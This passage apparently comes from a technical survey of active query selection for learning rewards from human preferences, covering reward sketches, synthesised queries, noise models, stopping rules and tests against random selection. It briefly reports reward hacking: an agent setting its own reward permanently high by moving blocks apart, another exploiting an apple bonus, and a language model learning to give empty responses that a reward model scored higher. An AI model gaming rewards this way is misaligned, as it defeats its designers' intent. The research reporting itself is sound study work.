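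Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena to provide data for the dynamics model. Another 10 person-hours went on the reward model, for which a contractor watched imagined clips and drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. This curve, called a reward sketch, carries far more information than one label per clip.

The first 500 clips showed random actions. The program then optimised the actions in another 200 clips, half for the highest predicted reward and half for the lowest, without using disagreement or novelty. Because it changed only the actions, the clips were always feasible according to the dynamics model, as with λ = ∞.

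On the cliff-edge arena, Rahtz and colleagues recorded 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training with ReQueST than with a standard reinforcement-learning agent, which fell off more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's unsafe events in training happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. The ReQueST agent was less capable, eating two apples on average, compared with three for the standard agent and one for random actions. In the arena with the blocks, only the ReQueST agents could do the task, because the standard agent learned to move the blocks apart and set its own reward permanently high.

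Rahtz and colleagues never compared the 200 optimised clips with another 200 random ones, so these results don't show that optimising the queries helped. The safety gain came from learning in an imagined arena, which random clips would also allow. When they trained reward models on different fractions of the sketches, with those of random and optimised clips mixed together, the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 sketches. By then, a better choice of clips may have had little left to improve.

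The split of human hours also limits how much time query selection can save. The reward sketches took only 6% of the 170 person-hours, so halving their number would save five hours. If ten tasks shared the dynamics model, it would take 16 hours per task, and the sketches would make up a larger share of the total.

Rare events still caused trouble when Rahtz and colleagues tried the original method's simpler labels (good, unsafe or neutral), with "good" reserved for the moment of eating an apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed this, and the resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple. Synthesis should be useful in such cases, but the reward model has to roughly recognise the event before a program can optimise towards it. Sketches avoided the problem by giving credit for approaching an apple.

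The learned simulator also produced bad labels. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to draw a reward of zero when a clip was too blurry to follow. This rule is sensible, but the zero reflects picture quality rather than what the person wants, and the reward model trains on it like any other label.

The optimised clips could also miss a flaw in the final agent. The sketches rewarded closeness to an apple rather than eating it, so Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 when the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and soon afterwards fell below 0.1, as it should when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by repeatedly approaching an apple and turning sharply away. The program had optimised its queries for predicted reward without this bonus, so it did not search for behaviour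 that exploited it. A high-reward query can reveal how an agent will exploit its reward function only if the program and the agent maximise the same quantity.

### Designing the environment as well as the behaviour

Sometimes no behaviour in the current environment would help the program learn a particular reward weight. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route over asphalt or a longer one over concrete. Neither route crosses grass, so the grass entry of Δφ is zero, and the person's choice gives no information about the weight on grass. If the program changes the short route from asphalt to grass in simulation, the person's choice between the two routes does give information about that weight.

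*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches over both environments and trajectories. For each imagined environment, it samples sets of reward weights from the posterior, keeps a few that differ widely, and finds the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. In an outer search, Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next environment to try.

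This also protects against some of the failures described above. Every trajectory shown is the best one for some plausible set of weights, so the program cannot show a car swerving aimlessly unless such weights favour swerving. The scores of Wilde and colleagues and of Lindner and colleagues have the same safeguard, but they work within a fixed environment.

In simulation, Tung and colleagues tested ten sets of true weights on each of three tasks: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food through a street network. The correlation between true and estimated rewards reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906, respectively. On the landing task, it passed 0.95 within four queries. A simpler method, which followed the policy for the average weights with some random exploration, levelled off at around 0.6.

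Removing either part of the method slowed learning or lowered the final accuracy. Guided search over environments also did better than choosing the same number of environments at random, except on the delivery task, where random routes in random environments were competitive. These routes didn't have to reach the customer, which made them more varied.

The user study gives a reason to doubt that exception. Twenty-five people answered six queries per task for each of three methods. The table shows medians, with reward accuracy again measured as a correlation.

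| Method | Accuracy, table | Accuracy, delivery | Ease of choosing (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Policy for the average weights | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

Random routes had looked competitive when the answers were simulated, but they did clearly worse when real people answered, and people found comparisons between them harder. All the differences in accuracy were statistically significant except the one between CRED and random trajectories on the table task. This is the best recent evidence that synthesised queries can work when people answer them.

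This work has limits. Tung and colleagues told participants which preferences to express, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so that they could compare the results with a correct answer. They measured the accuracy of the learned reward but not the quality of the robot's behaviour. The user study did not test goal-directed trajectories in random environments, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from designing the environment. Because the program maximises information gain, it may also generate an environment full of grass even if the robot will never cross grass.

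The method takes a lot of computation. If the outer search tries 20 environments and the inner one considers 10 sets of weights, each question requires 200 optimised trajectories. On the landing task, Tung and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning to produce these trajectories. Such training runs make the exact value of information impractical to compute. With one more set of trajectories, for the environment in which the robot will work, the program could estimate that value directly by checking how each answer would change which of those trajectories is best. Tung and colleagues did not try this, but they note that their framework can accommodate other objectives.

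*PRIMT* (2025) has a language model edit trajectories instead of optimising them numerically. When its feedback module, which is built from AI models, finds a clear preference between two trajectories, the language model changes a key step of the preferred one so that the preference should reverse. The original and the variant are otherwise identical, which helps the reward model attribute the preference to the right step. This is a sensible way to separate features that usually occur together, but *PRIMT* assumes that the edited step caused the preference, and a mistake by the AI models would teach the reward model the wrong cause.

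### Questions in words

Most methods for text have a language model write several questions and then score them, because a program can't adjust a sentence by tiny amounts as it can a steering angle. This is partly a return to pool-based selection, but with a newly written pool. It also limits the damage from a faulty score. If the program picks the highest-scoring of 15 questions, a strange question is at most 15 times as likely to be asked as it would be if the language model wrote only one.

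Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, choose among such questions by expected information gain. In the game of 20 Questions, where one player has to identify a person or thing that another has in mind, each turn works as follows:

1. The language model lists possible answers, and the program discards those that conflict with earlier replies.
2. The language model writes a varied set of candidate questions.
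3. For each question, the program obtains the language model's probabilities for the reply under every remaining possibility and computes the information gain from them.
4. The program asks the question with the highest score and adds the reply to the record.

In one illustration, the person to be identified could be Barack Obama, Elvis Presley or Hugh Laurie, among others. Asking whether the person is European scores 0.80 bits, because the answer is uncertain now but would be nearly certain once the person's identity was known. The answer to whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, but that question scores only 0.01 bits because knowing the person's identity would hardly help to predict the answer.

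This raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the language model to ask good questions. The rate more than doubled in over half of the set-ups and never fell. Choudhury and colleagues also report improvements in learning people's tastes in films, including when one model predicted the replies and a different model gave them. Using separate models is a useful check because otherwise the score and the replies would share the same assumptions.

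Step 1 causes most of the difficulty. Even a strong model such as GPT-4o often generated possibilities that contradicted earlier replies, and language models tended to generate the same few possibilities. Choudhury and colleagues therefore request varied batches, remove duplicates and give every remaining possibility equal weight. This only roughly approximates a posterior, because a far-fetched possibility counts as much as an obvious one.

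They also warn that questions can overfit to the list of possibilities. One way to write candidates is to show the language model the list and ask for questions that divide it evenly. Suppose the list has six people. "Is it Obama, Presley or Laurie?" divides it in half and scores one bit. If there are actually a thousand equally likely people, the question yields only 0.03 bits. A clip that exploits an ensemble has the same problem, because it scores well on the sample but provides little information about the distribution that the sample represents. In practice, showing the list worked well when the possibilities were distinct items, as in this game.

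*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes prompts that describe the posterior in words for a household assistant. One lists several complete preference profiles with their probabilities and includes a request for a single clarifying question. Another lists separate preferences, each with an independent probability. The second format is more compact, since ten yes-or-no preferences can combine into 1,024 profiles, but it omits correlations between preferences. If people who want the window open always want the fan off, one question should settle both, but a list of independent probabilities would still show the fan as uncertain.

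Other work does without an explicit posterior. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) starts with complete user profiles and removes one fact at a time, from the most specific to the most general. At each step, a language model writes the question that would recover the missing fact. Training on the reverse sequence teaches another model to ask about favourite genres before particular artists. This orders questions by generality rather than by how much each answer would change a recommendation, although broad questions often divide the possibilities well. The test also used a language model to play the user, answering from the same sort of profile that had generated the questions.

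The simplest option is to have a language model judge whether a piece of information would be useful. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) gives the model an objective and the conversation so far, then uses the probability that the model says yes as the score. This doesn't require sampling preferences or predicting replies, so it can rank almost any question. However, the probabilities need not be calibrated or comparable between models. They also aren't in bits or units of reward, so they can't be weighed against the burden of asking.

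## Whether people can answer the queries, and when to stop asking

In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum reported that an algorithm for synthesising queries had failed to learn to recognise handwritten digits because people could not answer its queries. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and says that people labelled such images very inconsistently. A person shown a meaningless image can only guess at its label. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang had earlier reported success with the same approach on mathematical functions, which return a definite value for any input.

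Keeping synthesised queries realistic would rule out the blurs, but people can find realistic queries hard too. If people don't answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the program overrates some queries and draws the wrong conclusions from the answers.

### Letting people say they can't tell

Angluin and colleagues responded to the failure by allowing the answer "I don't know". In one version of their theory, the learner may give any label to an example that gets this answer. If a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the program calls it. They also showed that "I don't know" does no more harm than a wrong answer, because an algorithm that tolerates a limited number of wrong answers can replace each "I don't know" with a guess.

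For comparisons, the answer "about equal" is more useful than "I don't know", because it indicates that the difference in reward is small. Write z for the reward of the left clip minus that of the right one, and δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. Bıyık and colleagues then use

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − z))

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + z))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(left) × P(right)

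The three probabilities sum to 1. Setting δ = 0 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The table uses δ = 1, as in their simulations.

| Reward gap z | "Left" | "Right" | "About equal" | "Right" under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The simulated people consistently gave fewer wrong answers when they could answer "about equal", and the program learned faster. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that it may have learned faster because there were fewer wrong answers and because the "about equal" answers were themselves informative.

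The extra option also partly fixes volume removal, because a pair of identical clips no longer gets the highest possible score. With δ = 1, an identical pair scores 0.642, and a pair whose rewards differ by 1.5, with either clip equally likely to be better, scores 0.665. But a pair whose rewards differ by 5, again in an unknown direction, scores only 0.515, although its answer yields 0.96 bits of information and the identical pair's answer yields none. This may be why information gain still learned faster than volume removal with the extra option.

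People differ in how small a difference they notice, so the program can learn δ along with the reward weights. It averages the information gain over plausible values of δ, counting only information about the weights. Bıyık and colleagues report that learning δ too caused no trouble in practice.

### Misjudging how reliable an answer is

Suppose people answer a yes-or-no query correctly 70% of the time, but the program uses a figure of 95%. If yes and no were equally likely at first, two "yes" answers raise the program's probability of yes to 99.7%, when it should be 84%. The program also calculates that a third answer would provide 0.01 bits of information on average, when the correct figure is 0.06, so it stops repeating the query too early.

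A wrong noise level does less harm if it is the same for every query. Reliability usually enters the Bradley–Terry model as a factor β:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz))

Doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, so training can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, which does not affect their order. This doesn't work if the designer has fixed the scale of the rewards, for instance by limiting the length of the weight vector, but the program can then learn β in the same way as δ.

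Rescaling can't compensate for noise that varies between queries. Suppose a program predicts that readers will pick the better of two proofs 95% of the time, but the proofs are so long that readers do so only 55% of the time. If either proof is equally likely to be better, the program calculates that a label will yield 0.71 bits, when it will yield 0.007. Contradictory answers also return the program's estimate to even odds, so the same comparison scores highly again and uses up more labels.

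Asking several people helps only if their mistakes are independent. Angluin and colleagues call an error persistent if the same question always gets the same wrong answer, so repeating the question adds no information. For example, if readers who can't follow two proofs tend to prefer the longer one, ten labels may all contain the same mistake.

### When no candidate reward is right

The most serious error is a reward model that can't represent what the person wants, because active selection can then make the result worse. Suppose a robot can move at any whole-number speed from 0 to 10. The true reward equals the speed up to 9 but drops to −5 at 10, where the robot knocks things over. The reward model allows only two possible rewards, the speed or minus the speed.

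Under both possibilities, speeds 0 and 10 have the largest gap, so comparing them has the highest information gain. The person prefers 0, and the program becomes 99.995% sure that slower is always better. Yet the faster clip is better in 45 of the 55 possible pairs, and enough random comparisons would have led it to the opposite conclusion. If an engineer later limits the robot to a speed of 9, the actively trained robot stands still and earns 0, while the robot trained on random comparisons earns 9. More active queries do not help, because comparing 0 and 10 still has the highest information gain.

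Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found this effect in simulations. They fitted a straight line to noisy data from a quadratic curve, choosing 100 measurement points either by information gain or at random, and averaged the results over 1,000 experiments. Choosing by information gain led to worse predictions than choosing at random. When the model could represent the curve, both methods reached the same accuracy, but information gain reached it faster. In this type of regression, the choice of points doesn't depend on the measured values, so surprising results can't change which points are chosen.

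The same pattern appeared in a preference-learning task where simulated people chose whether to accept a gamble, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The model assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people did behave this way, choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them at random. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, choosing queries by information gain led to systematically worse predictions.

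Overestimating the noise in people's answers reduced the damage in both tasks. In the regression task, Sloman and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to less confident predictions, not better queries. Their error measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, so lower confidence directly improves the score. A robot that picks the behaviour with the highest predicted reward might make the same choice as before.

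Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break the error into parts. Write f* for the true function, f̄ for the best one that the model can represent, and f̂ for the one it learns. Averaged over the situations met in use,

error = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

No choice of data can reduce the first term. The last term is positive when the model's limitations and its estimation errors shift the result in the same direction, and negative when they partly cancel. For instance, if the truth is 0 and the model's best value is 2, learning 3 gives an error of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, while learning 1 gives 4 + 1 − 4 = 1.

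They also prove an upper bound on the error that grows when the labelled data don't resemble the situations that arise in use. If one situation makes up 10% of use but only 1% of the training data, the bound multiplies the effect of misspecification by at least ten.

Tang and colleagues' acquisition function therefore multiplies information gain by two factors. One is higher for queries that make the labelled data more representative. The other is higher for queries where the current prediction is far from a rough estimate of f̄, because the errors are more likely to cancel there. In three simulated regression problems with a misspecified model, this score gave lower errors than information gain or random choice. But in two of them it also chose the least representative data of any method, so representativeness can't explain the whole improvement. None of the problems involved comparisons,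 and Tang and colleagues have no principled way to set the score's constants.

The guarantee in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) is also limited, because it covers misspecified classifiers only if the misspecification is no larger than the error one is willing to accept.

A simple precaution is to choose some queries at random. Sloman and colleagues recommend testing for misspecification and including more exploratory queries. In the robot-speed example, people would choose the faster clip in about 75% of random comparisons, which would quickly expose the mistake.

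### Telling people what to look at

A program can help people answer in the way its answer model assumes, instead of making the model fit people better. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu do this for a robot that has already seen some demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but give little thought to its distance from other people. Such demonstrations give misleading evidence about the neglected feature, and ordinary active learning has to use its first queries to correct for it.

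The method works as follows:

1. The program sorts the features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those they left unclear, and those that are irrelevant. It detects unclear features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify irrelevant ones.
2. It builds a new prior, which keeps the estimated weights of the well-taught features, treats the weights of the unclear ones as unknown, and holds the irrelevant ones near zero.
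3. It selects comparisons by information gain, which now favours clips that differ in the unclear features.
4. It tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those. The answer model then assumes that the other features have no influence on the choice.

Merker, Walker and Bobu simulated a robot arm that carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distracting objects, and the demonstrations left one or two of the relevant features unclear. They measured the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward function rated highest, which reflects behaviour more closely than the accuracy of the weights does.

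Without explanations, the new prior beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, across 20 combinations of scene and unclear features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one of those combinations.

In simulations where one feature was unclear, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The simulated people ignored every other feature, so their answers didn't show how to weigh the unclear feature against the rest. The method also limits the length of the weight vector, so as the weight on the unclear feature grew, the other weights shrank.

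In the user study, 12 people tried all four combinations of prior (old or new) and explanations (with or without). They answered ten queries for each of two tasks in the coffee scene. The new prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload, but participants did not significantly prefer them, and some disliked concentrating on a single feature.

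The set-up favoured the method because participants knew the four goals in advance and the program received the correct list of unclear features instead of having to detect them. In the simulations, when the program wrongly classified a well-taught feature as unclear, it discarded good information and started from a worse position.

### Choosing whom to ask

If annotators differ in skill, the program can choose a person as well as a query. Each annotator gets their own reliability β, and the Fisher information from their answer is

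information = β² p(1 − p) ΔφΔφᵀ

where p is the probability that this annotator picks the left option. Suppose a specialist has β = 3 and a novice has β = 1. If the options are equally good, the factor in front of ΔφΔφᵀ is 2.25 for the specialist and 0.25 for the novice, so the specialist's answer gives nine times as much information. But if the reward gap is 3, the factor is 0.0011 for the specialist and 0.045 for the novice, whose answer gives about 40 times as much.

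When one option is clearly better, a specialist will almost certainly pick it, as the program already expects, whereas a novice's error rate helps the program estimate the size of the gap between the options. A program that maximises Fisher information would therefore send close comparisons to specialists and clear ones to novices. Sending clear comparisons to novices is questionable, since the exact size of a clear gap seldom affects which behaviour is best.

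Liu and colleagues describe a framework that uses D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the annotator jointly. A programmer may judge code well and medical advice badly, but many other methods assume that an annotator is equally reliable in every context.

A reliability score can't represent a difference in values. Suppose 60% of annotators consistently prefer short answers and 40% consistently prefer long ones. A program that fits one reward function and a separate reliability score β for each annotator could give the second group a negative β, and would then treat every label from that group as evidence for the opposite preference. Personalised reward models avoid this by letting the reward depend on the annotator, but they need enough labels from each person or group. Which annotator is most informative also depends on whose preferences the designer wants to learn. Liu and colleagues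 point out that the designer must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a group's, an individual's or some robust combination.

### Rankings and response times

A comparison yields at most one bit, but a ranking of four items has 24 possible results and yields up to 4.6 bits. In the usual model of ranking, the person picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on, with probabilities proportional to e^r at each step. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

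Rankings also take longer to answer. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this while teaching a program to classify words as positive or negative. They timed more than 60 people on each type of richer question and simulated the answers from recorded human ratings. The last column of the table is the number of queries multiplied by the time each one takes.

| Task for each query | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per query | Total time |
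|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues choose the type of question by expected bits of information per second, because ranking needed 85% fewer queries than labelling but only about 42% less time, and picking one word of four took slightly less time than ranking all four. For their interface, ranking ten words at a time was best, and it cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. With a different model of response times, picking one word out of two was best.

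Because the answers were simulated, the test doesn't show whether people rank ten words as carefully as they label one. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue and context could violate their assumptions. The best type of question may also be different for reward learning than for words, since ranking ten video clips means watching all ten.

### When another question is not worth asking

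Bits per second can decide which question to ask next, but not whether to ask another one at all. Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract a cost from each query's information gain:

score = expected information gain − cost

The program asks the highest-scoring query if its score is zero or more, and otherwise stops. If the best score is zero or more, asking that query can't lower the expected total. The case for stopping when every score is negative has three steps:

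1. The information gain from a series of queries is the gain from the first, plus the further gain from the second once the first answer is known, and so on.
2. Information gain is submodular under the same condition as for batches, so each query in a fixed series adds, on average, no more than it would if the program asked it now.
3. Every query costs more than it would yield now, so the whole series costs more than it yields.

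Step 2 of this argument, which Bıyık and colleagues present as proof that the rule is optimal, can fail when the program chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. So can their guarantee for greedy selection. The rule fails in the following example. Four reward functions are equally likely, and every query costs 0.6 bits. The table gives the probability of a "yes".

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Gain if asked now |
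|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Query B | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 bits |
| Query C | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 bits |

No single query is worth its cost, so the rule stops immediately. Suppose the program asks query A anyway, then asks query B if the answer is "yes" or query C if it is "no". The second answer yields 0.90 bits, because the first answer indicates which follow-up is likely to be useful. Together the two answers yield 1.43 bits, which is more than their combined cost of 1.2. The rule can therefore stop too early, though it is still a reasonable heuristic.

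The rule also requires a cost in bits, whereas people's time costs money. If an expert's label costs $5, the designer has to decide how many dollars a bit is worth, which information theory can't determine. Bıyık and colleagues used simulations to set the constant in their cost function. For each of 100 simulated people, they found the value that would have stopped the questions once alignment with the true weights had levelled off. They then applied the average of these values to 100 new simulated people, and the program stopped close to the best point by its own measure, information minus cost. This calibration requires knowing the true weights, and it ignores the value of people's time.

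Martín-Urcelay and colleagues instead stop asking once the determinant of the posterior covariance falls below a threshold. The designer then doesn't have to decide how much each bit of information is worth, but still has to choose the threshold.

No fixed rate for converting bits to reward would be right for every query, because some bits matter more than others. In the earlier example with behaviours A and B, queries 1 and 2 provide the same number of bits, but only query 1 has any value (0.45 in reward). If each label counts as a loss of 0.1 in reward, the program should ask only query 1. Any fixed rate would value the two queries equally, so the program would ask both or neither.

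If the answer model is wrong, the rule can also stop too early, because the program uses the same model to estimate how much the next label would reveal. In the robot-speed example, the expected gain from every further comparison is close to zero after a single answer. With almost any penalty for asking, the program would stop there and assign a probability near 1 to slower always being better.

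## How active selection compares with random selection

Random selection needs no computation, and errors in the posterior don't affect it. An acquisition function has to save enough labels to make up for both advantages. Published results differ on whether it does, partly because many comparisons omit something needed for a fair test.

### What a fair test needs

In the basic design, two copies of a system start from the same model, draw candidate queries from the same source and receive the same number of labels. Only the rule for choosing queries differs. The label count has to include the initial labels and any used to tune the selection rule, because a real project would have to collect those too.

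The experimenter also has to choose the rule before seeing the results. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested several selection rules for classifying text. At least one rule beat random choice in 75% of their combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, but when each rule was compared with random choice separately, the rules won only 60.9% of the comparisons. The experimenter should expect a success rate closer to the lower figure.

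Repeated runs are necessary because training results depend partly on chance. If a system's score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a real gain of 2 points could easily be missed. With 50 runs of each method, as in the tests by Zhao and Jun, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

Simulated labellers make it practical to do many runs, but only tests with people can show whether actively selected queries are harder to answer. Comparisons of active and random selection should also measure the final policy's performance, because Zhou and Biyik found that reward models that differ clearly in accuracy can produce policies that perform about equally well.

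### Why selected labels can't measure their own success

Actively selected comparisons are a poor sample for estimating a reward model's error rate. Suppose a pool holds 900 easy comparisons, on which the model errs 5% of the time, and 100 hard ones, on which it errs 40% of the time. Its error rate over the whole pool is 8.5%. If half of the selected comparisons are hard, its error rate on the selected set is 22.5%. Two selection rules would also produce different samples, so their scores would not be comparable. A fair test therefore needs a separate set of randomly chosen comparisons.

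Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how to correct this bias by reweighting. Suppose the program picks M queries one after another from a pool of N, and q is the probability with which it picked the m-th one. The loss on that query then gets the weight

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

If a program picks the first of 100 queries uniformly at random from a pool of 1,000, the selection probability q is 0.001 and the chosen query's weight is 1. The weight would be 0.19 if the program had been ten times as likely to pick that query, and 1.90 if it had been half as likely. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the loss for a model fitted independently of these labels. The correction requires every remaining query to have some chance of selection, so a program that always takes the top score would sometimes have to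 pick at random.

The same weights can be used in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that they help small models such as linear regressions, where each data point affects the whole fit, but can be useless or harmful for neural networks. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) summarises their explanation, which is that overfitting makes a network's loss lower on its training data than on new data, while selecting difficult examples raises the training loss. These two effects partly cancel, so correcting only the second does not necessarily improve the network.

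A random test set can require many labels. Suppose two reward models pick different winners on 20% of comparisons, and one is right 2 percentage points more often overall. That difference reaches two standard errors only with about 2,000 test labels. The project may not have planned to buy more than that for training. Lowell and colleagues point out that collecting a large random sample to check whether active selection works defeats the purpose of active selection. A small early check doesn't solve the problem, because in their experiments a selection rule that did well at first did not always do well later.

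### A large test on language models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random selection while training four language models of up to seven billion parameters. The tasks were avoiding harmful replies, giving helpful ones and following general instructions. They first trained each model to imitate good responses, then trained it with DPO for 625 steps on comparisons of responses it had just generated. Both methods had the same labelling budget, and each setting was run three times.

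The labels came from AI judges, which included a weak reward model based on DeBERTa, a stronger one called Skywork, a safety-focused one called Beaver, and three versions of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge for each setting preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO, and how much average accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

The results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model. The table shows how many combinations had a higher average win rate with random selection, and how many had an average drop in benchmark accuracy of more than nine points.

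| Judge | Combinations | Random had the higher win rate | Collapses with random choice | Collapses with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 versions | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Random selection did better in 17 of the 27 cases. Many of the differences are within the noise, but some are larger. On the harmlessness task with GPT-5 mini as the judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones, with a standard deviation of about one point for each. On general instructions with the full GPT-5 as the judge, the largest model won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on selected pairs, so by that measure training on selected pairs had not helped.

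Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

The main exception was the small model Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. Its benchmark accuracy fell with random pairs, by an average of 9.6 points under the Beaver judge and 12.4 under DeBERTa, but hardly changed with selected pairs. The standard deviation of the Beaver drop was 15.9 points, which would fit one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing. The evidence that selection prevents collapses therefore comes from very few runs.

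Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern under DeBERTa on harmlessness, but the opposite on general instructions, where accuracy rose by 1.1 points with random pairs and fell by 9.4 points with selected pairs. Oh and colleagues conclude that selection may reduce variance where training is fragile, but that this benefit hardly justifies the extra computation.

These collapses show why win rate alone is not enough to compare selection rules, since a collapsed model can still win often. In one example, Gemma-2B's average response shrank from 206 characters to zero over 500 steps, while its win rate under Beaver rose above 70%. The model had learned to give empty responses because the reward model scored them higher.

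The experiment tested only the rule described earlier, which picks high-entropy prompts and then chooses pairs with a large predicted reward gap, so it did not test information gain.

High entropy here means that the language model assigns low probability to its own responses, which is true for any request for a poem, however well the model predicts human preferences. Preferring large gaps works against information gain more directly, because it favours pairs whose winner is already easy to predict. Selecting pairs by an ensemble's disagreement about the winner would have led to different choices.

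The second step is closer to the rules that Melikidze and colleagues found effective for DPO, but those rules needed weak responses to use as the rejected ones. The pairs here all came from one model, so few may have had a large gap in quality. The results are good evidence against this rule on fresh responses from small models, and weaker evidence against active selection in general. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other rules and no models with 70 billion or more parameters.

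### Finding the cause of a null result

When selection does no better than random choice, there are several possible reasons, and each predicts something that an experimenter can check.

| Possible reason | What to do | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| All the queries are about equally useful | Search a fully labelled pool for the best training set | Even that set hardly beats a random one on new data |
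| The uncertainty estimates are poor | Use a simulated labeller with known answer probabilities | The estimates barely correlate with the model's errors |
| The selected labels are too noisy | Put selected and random queries to several people each | People disagree more on the selected ones, and majority votes make selection work |
| The pretrained model needs few labels | Plot performance against the number of random labels, then repeat with a weaker model | The curve flattens early, and selection helps the weaker model |

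Gleave and Irving ran the second of these checks and found only a weak correlation. They also proposed a version of the first, in which a program repeatedly adds whichever data most improve accuracy on held-out comparisons. This would roughly estimate the best that any acquisition function could do, but it requires labels for the whole pool and an enormous number of training runs.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) describe a more practical way to study the value of labels. They give each comparison a weight in training, calculate how a small change in that weight would affect the finished reward model's performance on a target task, and adjust the weights accordingly. This is close to measuring each label's value in hindsight. On about 156,000 comparisons from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the learned weights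 reduced the loss on held-out science, mathematics and coding comparisons by 15%.

At least in that pool, the comparisons differed greatly in usefulness. But the method had already seen every answer and nearly 6,800 high-quality comparisons from the target domain. Part of the gain may come from discounting wrong labels, which no acquisition function could do before the questions were asked. The 15% figure therefore shows that the data could have been used better, but not how much of the benefit a program could have predicted before seeing the answers.

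Oh and colleagues favour the explanation that the pretrained models are strong and the pool is informative. This could account for a tie, but not for selection doing worse than random choice with all the GPT-5 judges, since a pool of equally useful queries would give both methods the same result. The selection rule is a more likely cause. High-entropy prompts may be an unrepresentative sample of the requests in the test, or pairs with large predicted gaps may teach the model little. Running each half of the rule separately would help distinguish these possibilities.

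### Labellers who make mistakes

Most early tests for simulated robots used a labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less perfect ones. Each of their simulated labellers departs from the ideal in one way:

- One answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, so close comparisons are noisy.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
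- One refuses to compare two clips if neither shows much of the desired behaviour.
- One answers "equal" when the rewards are close.
- One puts more weight on the end of a clip. Each earlier step counts 10% less, so a step ten before the end counts only 35% as much as the last.

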